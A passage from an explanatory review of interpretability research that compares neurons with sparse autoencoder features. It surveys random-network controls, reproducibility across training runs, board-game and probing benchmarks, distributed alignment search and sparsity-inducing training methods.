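Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, which also appear in flames and fox faces. Rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it. He proposes that neurons acquire related responses step by step during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

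The essay also estimates how common such neurons are. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes its preliminary finding that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and about 7% have two. Neurons in gated MLPs can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign counts as a pole. In 2023, Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

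Better tools probably explain part of this increase, but the definition matters too. If positive and negative activations are counted separately, a neuron with two unrelated meanings can count as two poles with one meaning each. The "diy" neuron also shows that related responses can form a long chain, and few neurons will count as polysemantic if the definition treats every link in such a chain as the same meaning. thezvi considers the work important but warns that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable.

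According to Shilov and colleagues' summary, *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, finds sparse computation by neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gives short descriptions that predict the neurons' strong activations. This is useful evidence about what neurons do when they are most active. However, in the toy networks and in the one-layer language model of Bricken and colleagues, strong activations made polysemantic neurons look more monosemantic than they were.

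Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that people can understand neural networks. IBTimes UK puts its valuation in February 2026 at $1.25 billion. That interest does not necessarily favour neurons over features, since Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes how the company earlier trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B and used the SAE's features to steer the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete account, because its role may change when it acts together with other neurons. The "an" group somewhat supports this concern, because someone could describe each of its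 six neurons correctly and still not predict that removing any one of them hardly changes the model.

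## Random dictionaries, untrained networks and repeated training runs

A dictionary's units may be easier to describe than neurons because the dictionary has found features the network learned, because of patterns in the text, or because there are tens of thousands of units to choose from. Researchers have tested the last two explanations by training dictionaries on untrained networks, keeping parts of a dictionary random, and training the same dictionary more than once.

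### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its starting weights, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
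- the same, but with the trained matrices for reading and predicting tokens left in place
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

The last version is a control that should score no better than chance. A language model described 100 random units from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in new examples activated the unit.

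In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised versions did worse in small models such as Pythia-70M. On measures of reconstruction, the randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control.

The trained and randomised models still had different kinds of units. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth. A unit that fires only on one token, such as "Tuesday", is easy to describe, but a network can have such a unit without having learned anything about what the token means.

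Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for the high scores, and found some support for each in toy models.

**Random weights preserve structure in the input.** Suppose the embeddings have the form x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. A random matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE may still find it.

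A random MLP can make dense noise look fairly sparse. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of input through a random two-layer MLP, one built from sparse features and the other dense Gaussian noise. Before the MLP, SAEs could reconstruct the sparse-feature input with far fewer active units than the noise. After it, the difference was much smaller.

They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

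In a March 2025 update to *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues followed up this work with a similar comparison on Pythia-1B and found that SAEs generally scored significantly higher on the trained network. The results may disagree because Pythia-1B is much smaller than the model in which Heap and colleagues found the closest overlap. Another possible reason is that Karvonen and colleagues used the network's starting weights, which Heap and colleagues found less similar to the trained model than random weights of matching size.

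The tests differ too. One SAEBench test edits the facts a model has learned about a city, for example so that it puts Paris in Japan but still associates the city with French. An untrained network has learned nothing about Paris, so a low score may reflect the network more than the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their tests are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network. The one exception to their result, a test of whether removing units affects only the intended concept, is hard to compare because the untrained network's accuracy starts much lower. The difference in tests does not explain the whole disagreement, though, because SAEBench also includes automated descriptions.

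To compare dictionaries with neurons, it is useful to measure how much higher the dictionary scores than the neurons in each network. If the dictionary scores 0.2 higher in both the trained and the untrained network, training does not explain the difference. None of these experiments measured this difference, because the researchers trained the SAEs on the residual stream and did not score MLP neurons alongside them.

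### Keeping part of the dictionary random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic data with known features. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200 random directions. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 units and about 20 active at a time to match the data.

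When all features were equally common, three of the four methods explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, matched only three of the 3,200 feature directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so it was possible to find the features from these activations.

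In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee the right features, even when the number of active units is correct. In Bal's toy network, the same problem came from choosing that number badly.

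Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines for language models, whose true features are unknown. Each baseline restricts what an SAE's encoder (its detectors) or decoder (its directions) can learn.

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
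- **Frozen encoder.** Each unit responds to a fixed random combination of the activations. Only its threshold and its decoder direction are learned.

The frozen encoder resembles the random rotations of image classifiers, but it has many more directions than the layer has dimensions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 units, of which about 160 are active at a time. Concept detection measures how accurately the single best unit identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing is the test with Paris and Japan.

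| Dictionary | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that passing the standard tests is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

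Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs overstates the result, because no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every test. The paper's headline figures use the best baseline for each test, so the 0.69 for concept detection comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen one. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

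The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random r is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, so training can make u point almost exactly along that feature, which gives the resulting direction a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. That is large compared with the typical similarity of about 0.02 between unrelated directions, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted changes as vanishingly small. Their results with a minimum similarity of 0.95 are better evidence for their claim. This minimum limits the learned part to 0.31, yet causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and concept detection from 0.66 to 0.64.

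Some of the tests may be too easy to pass. The causal editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone. An edit that does nothing never changes the target fact but always leaves the others alone, so it should score about 0.5. At one layer of Llama-3-8B, the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a useless one, because a frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.527.

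The results for concept detection are more troubling, because even a completely frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE. Among 73,728 units, some are likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance, and only the best one counts in the test. A layer has far fewer neurons, so a dictionary could beat them on such a test just by having more candidates. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

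### How many features reappear

If a dictionary recovers the features that a network uses, training it again should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 units, on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

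The order of units in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the units of the two dictionaries one to one and makes the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 units trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

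People could understand some of the unshared features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Shared features scored higher on average, but a single training run still misses some understandable features.

The share of features that recurred across training runs fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The share was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the older design, than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries of the older design.

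Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often the same feature appears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units on the residual stream of GPT-2, and matched features between runs by how close their decoder directions were. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, to about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

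Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used that ratio because unstable features fire less often. The unstable features also tended to detect superficial patterns. Substrings came up in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Even so, the unstable features from different runs lay in similar regions of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often learn the same subspace but different directions within it. They tested this on synthetic data with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a direction learned for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The circles in the modular addition network have the same ambiguity. In such cases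 the plane is a better unit than any single direction within it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a language model.

### The case against canonical units

Dictionaries of different sizes also differ in their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller meaningful parts). They argue that the units SAEs find are neither complete nor atomic.

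"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by adding units from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, using SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 units. Units with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. Units with a close match usually made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already in the dictionary. Removing the units they resembled solved this.

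Some units in the larger dictionaries resembled several units in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger dictionaries had combined those units. Suppose each input is a shape with one of three colours and one of three outlines. A dictionary with six units can represent a blue square with two active units, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine units can give each combination its own unit, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, for the same reason it favours absorption, although the first describes the data more simply.

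Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" split a unit for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, because a larger dictionary misses fewer features but also combines more of them into single units. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

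The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE has its own size and sparsity settings, so there is no more reason to call its units canonical than the ones it takes apart. A readable decomposition of "Einstein" also doesn't prove that GPT-2 computes anything from those parts, because it might have learned to represent Einstein as a single item.

### Why the neuron basis is reproducible

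Neurons avoid the problem of repeated training runs because the trained network already contains them. In Leask and colleagues' terms, the neurons of a given network are a unique and complete description of their layer, but many are not atomic because they are polysemantic.

A fixed rule is enough to give everyone the same units. Two laboratories that agreed on one random rotation would always get the same axes, but in image classifiers such axes match far fewer concepts than neurons do. Similarly, everyone who studies the toy network that computes absolute values of 100 very rare features will find the same 40 neurons, all of them polysemantic.

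Dictionaries can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Google used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its published collection for Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

Errors can also recur across training runs. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU SAEs were the most stable kind, with only 0.3% of features unstable in one version. But after Karvonen and colleagues improved their training of ReLU SAEs, these had the highest absorption of all the kinds they tested. Absorption lowers the training loss, so there is no reason to expect different starting weights to prevent it.

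The advantage of neurons also applies only within a single trained network. When Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer twice, features matched better between the two copies than neurons did. So there is good reason to prefer neurons for describing a particular network exactly, but perhaps not for finding units that recur across networks.

### What each control can rule out

| Control | Explanation that a clear pass makes unlikely | Problem that could remain |
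|---|---|---|
| Train the dictionary on an untrained network and compare scores | The score comes only from the text or the architecture | A unit reflects training but mixes several features |
| Keep part of the dictionary random | The score comes from the number of units, or from training only part of the dictionary | Full training introduces errors such as absorption |
| Train the dictionary again | The unit is an accident of one set of starting weights | The loss rewards the same error in every run |

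The controls can give different results, so one cannot replace another. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automated descriptions of the SAEs' features could still score highly, but very few of the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAEs.

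## Tests in which the concepts are known in advance

Untrained networks, random dictionaries and repeated training runs are indirect tests. Researchers can test for a particular concept more directly by labelling which examples contain it. They can then measure how few units it takes to detect the concept, and whether changing those units changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

### Chess and Othello boards

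Board games provide hundreds of labelled concepts, because the list of moves determines where every piece stands. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers that predict the next move from the previous ones. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The input never includes the board, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

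A linear probe can also recover the board from the model's activations. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept, and a linear probe does this using a weighted sum of the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each model's residual stream and checked them against simple facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these facts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. Their two metrics use the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of the concept's occurrences that it catches:

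F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

- **Coverage.** For each fact, find the single SAE feature that detects it best and record its F1 score. Coverage is the average over all the facts.
- **Board reconstruction.** Use 1,000 games to find every feature that is at least 95% precise for some fact. In 1,000 other games, predict a fact whenever one of its features fires, and calculate the F1 score of the whole predicted board.

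Suppose a feature fires only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Whenever it fires, the knight is there, but if it fires in only 40% of the positions with that knight, its F1 score for the knight is 0.57. This lowers coverage but not necessarily reconstruction, because other features can identify the knight in the remaining positions. Many SAE features did respond to such combinations, which is why reconstruction was well above coverage.

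| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results for each method. In a separate breakdown in the same paper, the chess SAEs score lower, at 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, still far above the untrained model and below the probe.

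SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual metrics (sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstruction), but the larger ones scored higher on both board metrics.

Trained and untrained models are much easier to tell apart in these tests than with automated descriptions, but this depends on the concept. For whether the player to move still has a queen, SAEs reached a reconstruction score of 0.95 on the untrained chess model and 0.97 on the trained one. The length of the game is already a good clue to whether the queen is still on the board. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude pieces on their starting squares, because an SAE on the model's first layer scored 0.52 with those pieces included, mostly from the position in the text, and 0.01 without them.

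The probe shows that the residual stream contains information that the SAEs fail to isolate, and the untrained model shows that most of what the SAEs do isolate comes from training. None of the baselines used neurons, so they don't show whether the chess model's MLP neurons would have done better or worse than the SAE features.

### Sparse probes on MLP neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested neurons in the strict sense, using activations taken just after the nonlinearity in the MLPs of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for over 100 labelled features, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

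An ordinary linear probe can give a weight to every neuron in a layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most k of them, so k = 1 asks whether one neuron is enough. The hard part is choosing the neurons, since a layer of 2,000 has about 1.3 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the feature.
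2. For small k, use an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best set among these. For larger k, train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeat.
3. Train a classifier on the chosen neurons and calculate its F1 score on new text.

Single neurons worked best for detecting the general context of a passage. The researchers found neurons for French text, US patent documents and Go code. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the Go neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not on the same word in other programming languages.

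In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one French-detecting neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest model, the increase on French text was only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore detect a concept very well even when the model barely depends on it.

Bricken and colleagues had found no comparable neuron for Arabic script in their one-layer transformer. That model has 512 neurons, whereas even the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000, so training may have been less likely to dedicate one to a single language.

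Compound words such as "social security" gave a different result. For each of 21 compounds, many individual neurons in early layers seemed to detect the pair of words almost perfectly when tested only against other pairs containing one of the two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" nearly perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, because it is the phrase that all three have in common.

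Sharing neurons in this way does little harm, since only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues considered this the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

A probe that needs several neurons is not enough to show superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe for that concept would do badly with one neuron and well with all three, even though each neuron had one clear meaning.

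High scores can also mislead. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score. Researchers can use labels to test whether a neuron responds to a chosen concept, but not to rule out that it also responds to concepts nobody labelled.

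### Probes on SAE features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAE features make better inputs to a probe than the model's ordinary activations. They assembled 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, applied to the hidden state at the last token.

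With so many SAEs available, one of them will beat a baseline by luck on some test set. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, and only then looked at the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

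Adding SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes, even though a few meaningful features might be expected to reduce overfitting when data are scarce. SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data. One feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, where 0.5 is chance, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

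SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the baseline use the whole text too.

The results count against SAEs as a tool for classification, but they aren't evidence for neurons. The logistic regression baseline could use every coordinate of the hidden state, and its penalty on large weights is the same after any rotation, so it has no preferred basis. Comparing SAE features with neurons as units would require giving both the same small k, which neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Kantamneni and colleagues did.

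A single unit had an advantage on one task. In a standard set of sentences labelled for grammar, one SAE feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the conflicting labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because nobody had fitted the feature itself to the faulty labels. Logistic regression had also revealed many of the errors.

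### Swapping a concept between two inputs

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids this problem by swapping values between inputs, as in the "carry the one" example. Let h₁ be the activation vector on the input to be edited and h₂ the vector on another input. The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. The edited vector is

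h′ = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁).

The edited vector matches h₂ along the directions in R and h₁ along all perpendicular directions. Training adjusts R until these edits change the answer as expected.

For example, suppose two neurons store a concept in the sum of their activations and something else in the difference. The vectors h₁ = (1, 3) and h₂ = (5, 1) have sums 4 and 6. Replacing the component of h₁ along R = (1, 1)/√2 with that of h₂ gives (2, 4), which has the sum of h₂, 6, and keeps the difference of h₁, −2. Swapping only the first neuron would give (5, 3), which has the wrong sum, 8, and changes the difference to 2. A rotation can therefore isolate a concept that no selection of neurons can.

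*RAVEL* applies this test to the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. Replacing the "continent" part of Llama 2 7B's representation of Paris with that of Tokyo should make the model continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but its answer for the language spoken in Paris should still be "French". The score averages success at changing one attribute and at preserving the others, as in the causal editing test with Paris and Japan.

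| Method | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Learned mask over plain coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that changed nothing would again score about 50%. By that standard the SAE features were not useful, and the plain coordinates were hardly better.

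The comparison between SAE features and plain coordinates was also uneven. The SAE features were selected with a linear classifier for how well they predicted an attribute, though a feature can predict an attribute without the model using it. The mask over plain coordinates was trained directly on the results of swaps.

Mueller and colleagues removed this difference in MIB by using swaps to learn a mask for plain coordinates, principal components and SAE features alike. The table shows the percentage of swaps in Gemma 2 2B that produced the expected answer, averaged over layers. The first two concepts come from multiple-choice science questions and the others from RAVEL.

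| Concept | Plain coordinates | PCA | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 82 | 78 | 70 | 88 |
| Position of the answer | 63 | 64 | 54 | 76 |
| Continent | 66 | 63 | 64 | 75 |
| Country | 53 | 47 | 49 | 57 |
| Language | 54 | 50 | 53 | 62 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features are no better than neurons as units of analysis. Plain coordinates had a higher average than SAE features in all 16 comparisons, including those on Llama 3.1 8B and the remaining tasks, although sometimes by a single point. At each method's best layer, SAE features led in three comparisons, each time by one point.

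In RAVEL and in every MIB task with an SAE comparison, these plain coordinates were dimensions of the residual stream, not neurons in the strict sense. The results therefore count against the SAEs, but they do not show how MLP neurons would compare.

The accuracy also isn't adjusted for how many units a mask selects. A mask that swaps 500 plain coordinates can score higher than one that swaps five SAE features, even if the five would make a much simpler explanation. A good basis should do well both on MIB, which measures whether a set of units controls a concept, and on k-sparse probing, which measures how few units are enough to detect it.

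One of MIB's concepts may have been the wrong one to look for. In two-digit addition, scores for the "carry the one" variable were at chance level in Gemma 2, and even DAS averaged only 54% in Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds with groups of periodic neurons, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

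DAS fits its directions one concept at a time. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda proposed comparing SAEs with an entire dictionary built from labelled concepts. This dictionary is an upper bound. If it can control a behaviour and an SAE can't, the SAE is at fault, and if neither can, the chosen concepts may be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues object that the method does not scale, because building the dictionary requires a good understanding of the model's internal computations.

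### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A supervised basis is a useful upper bound only if its success reflects what the model normally does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can change the output exactly as expected by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

A two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first neuron is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second neuron strongly affects the output, but it is 0 whether or not the concept is present. An input with the concept then gives the vector (1, 0), and one without it gives (−1, 0). If DAS chooses the direction (1, 1)/√2, replacing the first vector's component along that direction with the second's produces (0, −1). The second neuron now has a value that neither input gave it, so the output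 changes. DAS has found a direction that controls the answer, although the model never used the first neuron and the second carried no information about the concept.

Swapping either neuron alone would not change the output, so the neuron basis avoids the error in this example. But if the ignored direction and the dormant one were each a mixture of the two neurons, swapping a single neuron could cause the same error by activating the dormant direction.

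Makelov and colleagues conclude that a successful subspace swap needs further evidence, not that the method is unsuitable for interpretability. Feucht and colleagues provided such evidence for a subspace in Llama by showing that removing the 28 neurons that write to it damaged the model's arithmetic on ordinary questions.

### Maps flexible enough to fit a random network

DAS can only rotate the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map from activations to concepts can take any reversible form, then under fairly weak assumptions it can align any network with any algorithm for the task the network solves.

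The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activation vectors. Each activation vector then identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can assign it the correct value of the concept. The map can also send each swapped combination of values to an activation vector that produces the required output. The map may therefore be carrying out the whole algorithm itself.

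Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice with three kinds of map: one that left the neurons unchanged, a linear one like DAS, and a non-linear one that was a reversible neural network. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal. In a small trained network, leaving the neurons unchanged generally gave the worst results. Linear maps did well in early layers but much worse in the third, which would normally suggest that the network had stopped storing the two comparisons separately. The non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so that conclusion depended on the choice of map. The non-linear maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

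The second task used Pythia models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The concept was the order of the names. Only the larger models tested learned this task. Non-linear maps still aligned all of the models with the algorithm, and the alignment was perfect even before the models were trained.

One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, and that a researcher might not be able to learn the map from limited data or use it on new inputs. In one of their experiments, the non-linear maps never rose above about 50%. But they scored all their maps on held-out examples, so testing on new data is not a complete safeguard.

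The non-linear methods that succeeded in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* may have found concepts that a rotation misses, or their added flexibility may have let them perform part of the model's computation themselves. Running the same methods on untrained models would help distinguish these explanations.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after full training, roughly following the model's own ability. That is reassuring about DAS, but restricting the maps this way assumes that models store concepts linearly. Linear methods also vary in flexibility. A mask over the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream has one number to fit per coordinate, while 16 DAS directions have about 65,000 in total, so some of the advantage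 of DAS over plain coordinates could come from this extra flexibility.

The need for a non-linear map can also mean that researchers have labelled the wrong concept. The first study of the Othello model used a non-linear probe to recover which squares were black or white. A later study found that a linear probe was enough once the squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

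## Small language models trained to have readable neurons

In the experiments so far, researchers only chose how to describe a network that was already trained. They can also change the training so that features are more likely to line up with neurons. The neurons are still exact units that need no second network, but the change may make the model worse at predicting text.

### Softmax linear units

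Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this shortly before their work on toy networks. They replaced the usual nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP blocks with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its fraction, so a large value on one neuron suppresses the others in its layer. As vectors, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It leaves a feature on one neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a feature spread evenly over four neurons to a quarter of its size.

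With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU removed this disadvantage. Some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%.

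The normalisation step also let superposition back in, because it rescales the whole activation vector and features that SoLU had shrunk can grow again. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This check was informal, but it exposes a weakness in the ratings, which covered only strong activations from before the normalisation. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the ratings for this reason.

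### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. All the weights could be nonzero at first, and the number allowed to be nonzero fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero at various points in the network.

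A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron needs 100 weights to read all of a concept spread over 100 coordinates, but only one weight to read a concept that has its own coordinate. The limit therefore favours concepts that occupy few coordinates. It also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the axes would turn the sparse matrices into dense ones. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels and treat them as units alongside the neurons.

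### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task it closes a string with a single or a double quote, and in another it closes a list with one bracket or two.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes were neurons, channels inside attention heads, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge was a nonzero weight between two nodes. They trained an on/off switch for every node, held the switched-off nodes at their average activations, and penalised both task errors and the number of nodes kept. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

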